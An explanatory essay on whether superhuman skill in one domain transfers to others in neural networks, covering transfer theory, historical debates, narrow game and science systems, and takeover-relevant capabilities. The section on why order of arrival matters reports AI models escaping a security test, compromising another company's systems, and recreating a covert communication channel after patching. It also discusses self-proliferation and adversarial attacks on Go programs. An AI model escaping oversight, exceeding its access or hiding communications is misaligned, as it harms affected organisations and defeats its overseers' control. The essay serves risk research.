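# Whether superhuman competence in one domain transfers to others in trained neural networks

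## What transfer means and how it could be detected

A neural network is a program that learns its abilities from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. Some networks have become better than every human at one activity and can do nothing else. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, cannot transfer its skill even to similar games. By contrast, a single large language model, a network that learns mainly from text, can write software, prove theorems and find security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published when Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, describes it as strong across the board and "strikingly capable" at computer security.

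People who study the risk of an AI takeover have a practical reason to ask whether superhuman skill in one field brings skill in others. An AI system that tried to gain control against human resistance would probably need several abilities at once. If training it to excel at mathematics also made it excel at hacking and persuasion, its developers could end up with all three abilities after planning only for the first. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, but not yet general enough to match a typical person on most cognitive tasks.

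### Domains, specialists and generalists

A domain is a family of tasks that share inputs, outputs and a standard of success, such as chess, competition mathematics or computer intrusion. A system is superhuman in a domain when it does better than the best human experts there, but people grade the same systems differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats Go, chess, shogi and protein structure prediction as convincing cases of superhuman performance. On the "Levels of AGI" scale, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, a superhuman system must outperform 100% of humans, and AlphaGo is one grade lower, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. This difference matters less for Go than for something like persuasion, where nobody keeps a ranking of the best humans.

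A specialist is a system that is trained for one domain and works only there. A generalist is a single network that is trained for many domains and usable in all of them.

How narrowly domains are defined affects how much transfer one will find, and the technical literature on transfer defines them very narrowly. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) mainly covers cases in which the task stays the same, and two sets of photographs can count as separate domains because they came from cameras of different resolution. Transfer between two such sets is weak evidence about whether skill transfers between chess and hacking.

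### The stages of training

Developers usually train language models in stages, and transfer can happen in any of them. The first and broadest stage is pretraining, which uses a very large body of text or other data. The network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of the data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make the true next piece slightly more probable. The text includes chess games, proofs, accounts of break-ins and sales advice, so a pretrained model has trained on text from nearly every domain before anyone tries to measure transfer between them.

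In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues training the network on requests paired with good answers, and the network learns to imitate the answers. The procedure is much the same as in pretraining, but the data are narrower and more carefully chosen, such as a few thousand solved geometry problems.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a network without giving it model answers to copy. The network makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely next time. Because the network is not copying a human, RL can take it past human level, as happened in Go. RL needs a reliable grader that takes little effort to run. Proof checkers and software tests work well, but there is no automatic test for whether a political strategy worked. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis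 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, dangerous cyber skills have advanced further than others partly because training favours skills that are easy to validate.

### The transfer formula

Transfer from task A to task B is the change in performance on B that training on A causes, with everything else held fixed:

transfer(A → B) = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B without training on A)

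A positive value means that A helped, and a negative value means that it hurt. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the harmful case. Its "negative transfer gap", as Zhang and colleagues restate it, subtracts in the same order but uses errors instead of scores, so a positive gap means harm.

An invented example shows how the subtraction works and how it can mislead. Suppose a language model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of computer intrusion. Its developer trains one copy further on mathematics problems and another on ordinary text, using the same amount of computing for each. The mathematics copy scores 46 and the text copy scores 43. The text copy is the fairer baseline because it also had extra training, so the mathematics contributed 3 points. Comparing with the original model would overstate the transfer as 6 points. The developer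 then builds a product by training on mathematics and intrusion exercises together, and it scores 75. A copy trained on the intrusion exercises, with ordinary text in place of the mathematics, scores 74, so the mathematics accounts for 1 of the 35 points the product gained. An outsider who sees only that the product is good at both may suspect that the mathematics made it good at intrusion.

It is hard to hold everything else fixed. Removing A from training either shortens the training or requires other material in its place, and the result depends on the choice of material. For the largest models, the comparison also requires a second, very expensive training run, which few people outside the developer could attempt.

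Researchers also differ on when to measure performance. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, train a network on a sequence of tasks and write R(i, j) for its accuracy on task j after it has finished training on task i. Their "forward transfer" is the average of R(i−1, i) − b(i), where b(i) is the untrained network's accuracy on task i. It measures how much the earlier tasks help before the network trains on the new one. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead averages R(i, i) minus the accuracy of an independent model trained only on task i. A head start that soon disappears with training on the new task would raise the first measure but not the second.

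*Weighted Multisource Tradaboost* (2019) distinguishes three possible benefits of earlier learning: a higher starting level, faster improvement and a higher final level. The final level is what matters for superhuman skill, and it is also harder to raise. In the paper's tests of a boosting algorithm, an older technique than today's large networks, earlier learning did not always raise the final level, even between related tasks. For language models, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) introduced a Transferability Index, which is positive when gains in mathematics extend to another domain and negative when performance in the other domain gets worse. Gains transferred in some of the models it compared but not in others.

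Training on one task can harm performance on another in two ways. Negative interference is a drop in performance on one task caused by training the same network on others. *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021) points out that even related tasks can have contradictory requirements. Forgetting is the loss of an ability the network already had when it trains further on something else. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments help to separate the two. They made 20 versions of a task in which a network reads handwritten digits, each with the digits rotated by a different fixed angle. A plain network trained on the versions one after another, with a single pass through each, ended with an average accuracy of 53%. Its accuracy on the versions it had learned earlier fell by an average of 8 percentage points. With five passes through each version, that drop grew to 40 points. The same network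 reached 83% in a single pass when the researchers shuffled the examples from all 20 versions together, so it had enough capacity for every version, and the order of training caused the harm. Language models train under both conditions, first on a broad mixture in pretraining and then on narrower stages in sequence.

### Three ways for one skill to follow another

Suppose a model becomes superhuman in domain A and later in domain B. Training on A may itself have improved the model's performance in B, because the network can reuse something the two domains have in common. This is transfer in the strict sense.

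The developers may also have trained for both A and B. Companies that sell general-purpose models want them to be good at coding, science and conversation, and they collect data and graders for each. Scores on A and B then rise in the same model at about the same time, although neither has caused the other. Joint arrival means that several skills reach a high level in one model at about the same time, whatever the cause.

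A model may also use its skill in domain A to build skill in domain B. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises this possibility, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that uses its strong research skills to build social skills for itself. Such a model might write the training data, design the exercises and train a successor. We can call this "construction".

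The formula isolates transfer by holding training on B fixed. In joint training, the score on B rises because developers trained the model on B, and removing the training on A would change little. In construction, finishing training on A may leave the score on B unchanged. The score changes later, after further work that people could in principle observe or forbid.

All three routes bear on takeover, because an intruder's skill threatens a computer system in the same way whichever route produced it. The routes differ in what would stop them. A developer who wants a model that is good at mathematics but not at hacking can leave intrusion exercises out of its training. This helps against joint training, but fails to the extent that skill at mathematics transfers to hacking. To stop construction, the developer would have to control what the model may train and how much computing power it can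 reach.

The routes are difficult to tell apart from outside. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking and attributes its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Whether this counts as transfer may depend partly on where one draws the line between domains, because writing code and exploiting its flaws overlap so much. Testing the explanation would require a copy of the model without the extra training in code.

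### Which skills matter for takeover

Takeover-relevant skills are abilities that would help an AI gain control against human resistance. Bostrom lists six of them, which he calls superpowers. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. The two lists overlap heavily:

- AI research: Bostrom's "intelligence amplification", by which an AI improves itself. Shevlane and colleagues include building new AI systems and adapting existing ones.
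- Hacking: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities while evading detection. For Bostrom it is a way to steal hardware and money, and to escape human control.
- Persuasion and deception: Bostrom has one entry, social manipulation. Shevlane and colleagues separate the power to change what people believe and do from the skill of keeping up a lie.
- Strategic planning: reaching distant goals over opposition. Shevlane and colleagues split this into political strategy and long-horizon planning, and want the planning to hold up in novel settings without much trial and error.
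- Weapons and military technology: this includes help with building a biological weapon.
- Earning money and spreading: Bostrom's economic productivity, and what Shevlane and colleagues call self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of its environment, earns revenue and rents computers to run further AI systems.
- Situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether it is under test or in real use. This appears only in the 2023 list.

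Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Shevlane and colleagues are concerned with harm on the scale of, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths, which an AI might cause with much less capability. Even this lower threshold is hard to measure precisely. The website TakeOverBench matches the capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list to public tests, and it uses a forecasting benchmark as a proxy for political strategy.

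Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these capabilities, and note that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing one. An AI with a lot of money but no skill at persuasion could pay persuasive people, so a takeover would not necessarily require one network to have every skill.

### Why the order of arrival matters

If AI models gain skills one at a time, people have a chance to respond. For example, when a model is good at hacking but bad at persuasion, people can study it, fix the software it breaks into, and restrict who can use it while it still lacks most of what it would need to take over.

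Hacking has partly tested this reasoning. In early 2024, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, according to the UK's AI Security Institute. In the institute's 2026 tests, a model given explicit instructions and network access carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years is a fair amount of warning if people act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to one timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had been coordinating exploits over shared infrastructure weeks earlier. OpenAI patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, and within days the agents had recreated their communication channel.

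If hacking, persuasion and AI research all passed expert level in a single release, evaluators who had tested for all three would discover them together, with no chance to gain experience with any one of them on its own.

Separate arrival also has a downside. The other skills keep improving while the last one lags, so by the time it arrives they are stronger than they would have been if all the skills had arrived together. If skill at AI research arrives early, it could help build the missing skills faster than the earlier pace would suggest.

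### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can measure transfer directly only by training matched networks, and these experiments usually involve models much smaller than the ones that cause concern. Researchers therefore also need indirect evidence. Statisticians look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers who study the inside of networks look for circuits, sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and check whether two skills use the same ones.

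| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Conditions under which training on A should help or hurt B | Whether real networks and tasks meet those conditions |
| The record of specialists and generalists | That superhuman skill can stay narrow; that one network can hold many skills | How much of the pattern comes from the developers' choice of training |
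| Controlled training experiments | The size and direction of transfer | Whether the result holds in much larger or superhuman models |
| Studies of network internals | Whether two skills share circuits | Whether sharing alone would produce the second skill |
| Statistics across models | Whether scores rise together | Whether transfer or joint training is the reason |
| Capability evaluations | Which skills a model has, and roughly when each arrived | How the model came by them |
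| Developers' measurements of their own research automation | How near construction may be | Whether AI research skill can in fact produce the other skills |

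## What theory predicts about transfer and generality

If an excellent chess player negotiates for the first time and judges offers the way she judges moves, learning theory can put an upper limit on how often she will be wrong. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) derived this limit in *A theory of learning from different domains* with more modest cases in mind, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user.

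### A ceiling on error in a new domain

The theorem concerns a predictor h that answers yes-or-no questions. Here the question is whether a move, or an offer, is a good one. The source S is the domain where h was trained (chess), and the target T is the new one (negotiation):

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- error_T(h) is the share of offers the player misjudges.
- error_S(h) is the share of chess moves she misjudges. For a superhuman player it is close to zero.
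- d(S, T) is the distance between the domains. Take any two rules of judgement that the learner could have adopted, and compare how often they disagree about chess moves with how often they disagree about offers. The largest such gap is half the distance. It is large when two rules can look alike at the chessboard and come apart at the bargaining table.
- λ is the error of the best single rule for both domains, with its chess errors and its negotiation errors added together. In chess, whatever hurts the opponent helps you. In a negotiation, a deal that leaves the other side something may be better for both. If no available rule gets both right, λ is large, and training on chess alone cannot be relied on to produce a good negotiator.

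The full theorem has one more term, for the error in estimating the distance from a limited sample.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the player misjudges 1% of chess moves, half the distance is 0.20 and λ is 0.04. She will misjudge at most 25% of offers. If she becomes perfect at chess, that limit drops to 24%. Improving at a source task she is already good at hardly changes the limit, because the other two terms depend on the pair of domains and on the rules the learner can represent.

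For large neural networks the guarantee is usually empty. A big network can distinguish a chess position from a bargaining transcript, so the rules it can represent include two that agree on every chess move and disagree on every offer. Half the distance is then 1, and the ceiling on error is at least 100%, which rules nothing out. A much simpler learner cannot treat the two domains so differently, which shortens the distance, but it has to fit both with one simple rule, so λ tends to rise. Transfer can still succeed when the guarantee is empty, but this theorem cannot predict whether it will.

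The theorem also assumes that both domains have the same kind of input. In *A Systems Theory of Transfer Learning*, Cody and Beling (2021) distinguish differences of structure, where the domains have different sets of possible inputs or outputs, from differences of behaviour, where the sets are the same but the probabilities differ. A chess program that reads board positions cannot take an offer as input. A language model receives both as text, which removes the structural obstacle, but how much the two bodies of text differ still matters.

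Ben-David and colleagues also examine how useful source data are to a learner that has a little target data. The learner gives weight α to errors on the target and 1 − α to errors on the source. The weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ). In their sentiment classification tests, intermediate weights did better than using only the source, only the target, or all examples equally. With plenty of target data, the best α moves towards 1 and the source matters less. On this theory, transferred skill should matter most where examples or graders are scarce, as they are for political strategy, and least where a developer can generate unlimited practice problems.

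### What a learner gains from many tasks

Modern networks train on thousands of tasks rather than a single one such as chess. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) analyses a learner that faces an "environment" of related tasks and looks for something that helps with all of them. Baxter's simple example is recognising handwritten characters. Straightening, centring and rescaling each character helps with every letter, so a learner that discovers this first step on some letters can reuse it on the rest.

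For neural networks that share internal features between tasks, Baxter proves that the number of examples needed for each task grows no faster than in proportion to

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks learned together, a is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible sets of features. With invented values of 100 for a and 10,000 for b, and ignoring constants, one task learned alone needs 10,100 examples. A hundred tasks learned together need 200 each, and ten thousand tasks need 101 each. The tasks split the cost of finding good features, while a never shrinks.

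Features learned from enough tasks should also suit new tasks from the same environment. Baxter cites an experiment in which a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters worked unchanged for learning 2,600 others.

Baxter assumes, without trying to establish it, that new tasks are related to the training tasks in the sense that they come from the same distribution. This is easy to accept for recognizing different Japanese characters, but much harder for chess and computer intrusion. The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks. If the best attainable error averages 5% across that distribution, it can be 50% or more on at most a tenth of tasks, weighted by how often they occur. The result doesn't identify which tasks those are, and persuasion could be one of them.

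Baxter also warns that a learner with only one task will probably extract lessons specific to that task. His theory therefore gives little reason to expect generality from a system that masters Go, and some reason to expect it from one that trains on very many different tasks. Even then, the benefit is that the system needs fewer examples, so a specialist with unlimited practice material might end up just as good.

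### Why the no-free-lunch theorems settle little

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, seem to rule out a general learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) quotes a version in which no single learner can achieve high accuracy on every problem.

Suppose, for example, that a learner has to answer three yes-or-no questions it has not seen before. If all eight possible sets of correct answers are equally likely, whatever the learner has seen so far, then every method of guessing gets an average of one and a half answers right. A method that does better than this on some of the eight sets does correspondingly worse on others.

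Wolpert's theorem assumes that all possible datasets are equally likely. Almost no data drawn that way can be compressed much, whereas real datasets are highly compressible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* makes this difference precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces a given set of data. The paper finds that neural networks have a matching bias towards simple patterns. Convolutional networks, though designed for images, have a simplicity bias that is relevant even to tables of data unrelated to images.

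One kind of learner can do well on many real problems, as humans do, but training on one problem helps with another only if a joint description of the two is shorter than two separate descriptions. Chess and negotiation might each have a short description, yet those descriptions might share nothing. No theorem about all possible problems can show whether two particular problems overlap in this way.

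### The ideal generalist of "Task Ecologies"

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, presents a theorem that applies directly to generalists. It specifies which differences between states of the world a language model must track to predict text as well as possible. Merging two states makes the model's predictions worse if they lead to different next words in some training context, and otherwise does no harm.

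He measures the damage as excess loss, which is the model's prediction error minus the error that would remain even for a predictor given the true state of the world. Excess loss cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when the model merges only states that the training text never distinguishes.

If a generalist has zero excess loss on an equal mixture of data from T tasks, it has zero excess loss on every one of them, because an average of non-negative quantities is zero only if each quantity is zero. It therefore matches every specialist on that specialist's task. A specialist has no such guarantee on other tasks. For example, a model that predicts chess moves might represent a calm opponent and a furious one the same way if the best move is the same against both, but a negotiator needs to tell them apart. On any mixture of tasks where the missing distinction matters, the ideal generalist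 predicts strictly better than that specialist.

The guarantee holds only if the average excess loss is exactly zero. An average excess of 0.01 over 100 equally weighted tasks could mean no excess on 99 of them and an excess of 1 on the last, where a specialist could easily win. Dalla Riva also shows that some excess loss is unavoidable if no setting of a network's weights can preserve all the necessary distinctions. In that case the guarantee no longer applies, and a specialist of the same size could devote its whole capacity to one task.

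Dalla Riva adds a penalty for complexity to model which distinctions a network under such pressure would lose. A distinction is worth keeping if it improves prediction by more than β times the complexity it adds, where β is the strength of the penalty. The network first loses the distinctions that improve prediction least for the complexity they add. These can include important ones, such as whether a proof is valid or a program is correct, which he notes may only slightly affect the next word. Later training that tests directly for validity or correctness can restore these distinctions.

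One of his experiments bears on how much exposure a model needs to learn a skill. He trained tiny models on code in Lisp, a programming language full of brackets, and varied the share of the training code that kept its brackets. He did not label any example as balanced or unbalanced. He then measured how much better each model predicted correctly bracketed code than code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002 for a model that had seen no brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the code had them and 0.78 when all of it did. If larger models behave similarly, removing most of the material about a dangerous skill from the training data may leave much of the skill intact.

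Dalla Riva says that his theorem describes the best possible predictor and does not show that ordinary training finds it. Predicting text perfectly is also different from being superhuman, since a perfect predictor of human chess games would predict the human mistakes. The generalist in the theorem has trained on every task in the mixture, so the result supports the idea that competence in several tasks can emerge together when a model trains on all of them. It leaves open whether training on one task would have produced competence in the others.

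### One compact core, or many pieces

None of this mathematics can determine how much chess, hacking and persuasion have in common, which is an empirical question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought they had a lot in common and that this overlap would determine how superhuman AI arrives. He debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and developed his argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

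Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human species. As he and Bostrom observed in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who watches both can learn to do either. People also prove theorems and fly to the Moon, though neither skill helped their ancestors survive. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only some millions of years ago, and the human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same structure. Evolution therefore had little room to add separate faculties for mathematics, engineering and politics. Yudkowsky concluded that it had improved a small set of learning and planning abilities that turned out to work on nearly everything. On this view, an AI with equivalent abilities would become good at many things at about the same time, including the dangerous ones.

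The range of human achievement strongly suggests that different skills rely on some shared cognitive machinery. The existence of that machinery is weaker evidence that the skills arrive together. A chess grandmaster has all of it and still has to learn to negotiate. It explains why she could become good at either activity, but the skill comes from practice. An AI might practise much faster than she can, at least where the practice does not depend on slow experiments or other people's reactions.

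Yudkowsky's view would be hard to defend if a system matched the best humans at research and long-range planning in several fields but still needed as much training as a weaker system to master an unfamiliar one. The earlier evidence from chess is less decisive. Many people once considered chess the highest form of thought, yet a computer beat the world champion in 1997, when no program could hold an ordinary conversation. Yudkowsky can reasonably answer that chess programs never had the general core. But unless someone specifies in advance which systems have that core, any uneven pattern of abilities will fit the theory.

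Hanson thought that competence consists mostly of content, meaning the many facts, methods and tools that people or machines acquire more or less one at a time. He defended Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand. He argued that no single insight into mind design would replace all that content. Economies also grow by accumulating small improvements, and firms copy and buy what others have found, so he did not expect one AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world in everything at once.

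Hanson could be right that competence consists of many unrelated pieces but wrong about when they arrive. They will arrive one at a time if people have to enter them by hand, but they can arrive together if a single training run includes text about all of them, which is how developers now pretrain language models. The strongest evidence against him would be a general training method that, with little engineering for any particular field, overtook purpose-built systems in many fields within a short time. Contests between general and specialist systems have since tested this.

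### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that AI would surpass people at practically everything but argued that no single system had to. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a model he calls "comprehensive AI services". In this model, AI developers automate their own work step by step, and the automated process produces systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component. Together, these systems cover everything people want done, including developing new services.

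Drexler separates learning from competence, which Yudkowsky tends to conflate in his argument. A process that could learn any skill does not already have every skill, and a system it produces for one job need not have the abilities needed for another. This seems right, and it shows that a world could have superhuman performance in every domain without having a superhuman generalist.

Developers might not choose to build that world. In Baxter's formula, tasks learned together split the b examples needed to find good features, whereas each task learned separately needs all b. That favours training one broad network and adapting it. Drexler allows his services to share components and broad knowledge of the world. But if a thousand services run on copies of the same network, each copy may have the skills of all of them, and only its instructions and permissions keep it narrow. It would count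 heavily against Drexler's forecast if specialists built from scratch regularly did worse at their own tasks than generalists that cost no more to build and run.

His scheme also leaves room for construction, since a service that develops other services could build a missing takeover-relevant skill on request.

### Is evolution a fair model of training?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on human evolution resembling the training of a network, but the two differ greatly in some ways. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte. It has no room for chess openings or contract law, so it could only specify a brain that learns such things. That limit may be why evolution arrived at a compact core. Training a neural network adjusts its weights directly, and a large network has room for an enormous amount of separate content. It might become broadly competent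 by accumulating that content, as Hanson described, without needing a compact core. There is still some pressure to compress, because the training data usually contain far more than the weights can store word for word.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. When selection began to favour the underlying abilities, large gains were easy to make, so the change looks abrupt in hindsight. AI developers pursue useful abilities from the start, so they should make the easy gains early and see steadier progress. This is mainly an argument against a sudden jump, since skills could still improve together more gradually.

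Culture complicates the comparison as well. No single person could get to the Moon by intelligence alone, and much of what separates modern humans from their ancestors of 50,000 years ago is accumulated knowledge. A language model gets a large share of that knowledge from its training text. If culture caused most of the human leap, AI systems have already had much of the benefit, and the leap is weaker evidence of what a better learning mechanism would add. Humans are also only one example, and one subject to selection bias, because only a species with general intelligence could ask how it acquired that intelligence.

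The resemblance is closest in the breadth of the training. Human ancestors had to find food, make tools, raise children and outwit rivals with the same brain, so n, the number of tasks in Baxter's model, was large. Although human history includes no example of a creature becoming general by mastering a single game, it is some evidence that a system can become general by coping with many demands at once.

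## Superhuman systems that stayed narrow

Several programs have mastered a single game without becoming good at anything else. DeepMind trained AlphaGo to imitate human moves in about 30 million Go positions, then improved it with reinforcement learning on games it played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. Both programs could only choose Go moves and estimate who was winning.

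### AlphaZero: one method, three networks

In 2017 DeepMind removed most of what was specific to Go from this method and called the result AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the training, which starts with a network whose weights are random. For any board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore promising continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides of each game this way. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the move probabilities closer to the search's choices and the estimates closer to the actual results. The updated network improves the next round of search, and the process repeats.

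The researchers supplied the rules of each game, but no examples of human play or strategic advice. They used the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, except for the amount of random variation in the moves tried during training.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
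| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training |
| Result over 100 games | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Moves the network can output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |

AlphaZero's margin over people was measured only indirectly, because all three of its opponents were programs that already played at or above the level of human champions. Its training times were short because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games.

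Each column of the table describes a different network, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance from random weights for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that the shogi network cannot play Go well. Without modification, it could not play Go at all, since its outputs represent only shogi moves.

Silver and colleagues do not report trying to start the shogi network from the chess network's weights, so their results cannot show whether chess training would have helped. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) says that developers generally trained such models from scratch for every game, and that few researchers had studied transfer between distinct games. The paper proposes a way to match the moves of two games, which it needed before it could transfer a complete network between them.

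AlphaZero was therefore a general method that produced narrow competence. A developer with such a method can train a new specialist network in a day or two, even if nothing transfers from one network to the next. However, AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, which let it simulate the consequences of every move and score every finished game. No comparable simulator exists for persuasion or political strategy.

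### Poker, proteins and weather

Poker has hidden cards, and playing it well requires bluffing, which seems closer to the deception that worries people who study AI takeover. Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, shows that superhuman skill can be narrow. However, Vitalab's *Superhuman AI For Multiplayer Poker* (2019) points out that Pluribus does not use neural networks. It therefore provides no evidence about how networks generalise.

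Brown and Sandholm (2019) computed Pluribus's basic strategy by having it play poker against copies of itself, starting with random play. After each simulated hand, the algorithm worked out how much more each alternative action would have earned, and made the more profitable actions more likely in future. This took eight days on one 64-core server and cost about $144. Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than $1 million at poker, then played 10,000 hands against Pluribus in rotating groups of five. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand), which Brown and Sandholm consider a very high win rate against such players. The standard error was 0.025 big blinds, so the result is less certain than AlphaZero's 28 wins and no losses in chess.

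The poker program Pluribus decides when to bluff by calculating what it would do with every hand it could be holding, and balancing those choices so that its bets reveal little about its cards. It does not adapt to its opponents' habits and cannot talk to them. Its skill at bluffing gives no reason to expect it to lie well outside poker, though we might expect that of a person who bluffed this well.

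AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 experimentally determined structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports its results in a blind competition held in 2020. Its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. People cannot predict these shapes by inspection, so rival methods have to serve as the benchmark in place of human experts.

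AlphaFold 2 outputs coordinates and estimates of its own confidence, and cannot explain what a protein does or plan an experiment. It generalized slightly beyond its training on single protein chains, since it could predict how some pairs of chains fit together once researchers adapted the input. DeepMind got considerably better results by training a new version, AlphaFold-Multimer, on the combined structures.

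Learned weather models are also accurate but narrow. DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) found that GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures, over forecasts of up to ten days. GraphCast still needs a conventional system to estimate the current weather, and it predicts only the quantities in its training data. Microsoft's Aurora (Bodnar et al., 2025) also forecasts air pollution and ocean waves, but its developers trained it further on data for each.

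### Failures inside the domain

A superhuman system may not have mastered all of its own domain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary network to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

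The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" (steps of search) per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at that setting. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary itself loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records. Playing without computer help, the expert beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

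KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the repaired networks at 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more repairs. In the first, they alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

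| Defending program | New adversary's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in its training | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more again | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the adversary's 65% win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separate adversary beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

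Most of the reliable attacks again used a ring, with a different size, position or arrangement of stones inside. People find the differences subtle and can defend against all of the rings about equally easily. Each defender learned to beat the rings it had trained on but remained vulnerable to new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of choosing moves may rarely create such positions.

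The adversary had an unfair advantage because it could practise against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. No human champion has had to face an opponent with that advantage. But this cannot fully explain KataGo's losses, since amateurs easily learn to recognise the ring. KataGo is superhuman in the positions that normally arise between strong players, but much weaker in some unusual ones.

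Researchers have found similar failures in video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Atari games in ways that should make them no harder for a person. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so a network can learn to judge the ball's height from the paddle. The researchers kept that paddle still while the ball travelled towards the network's side. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

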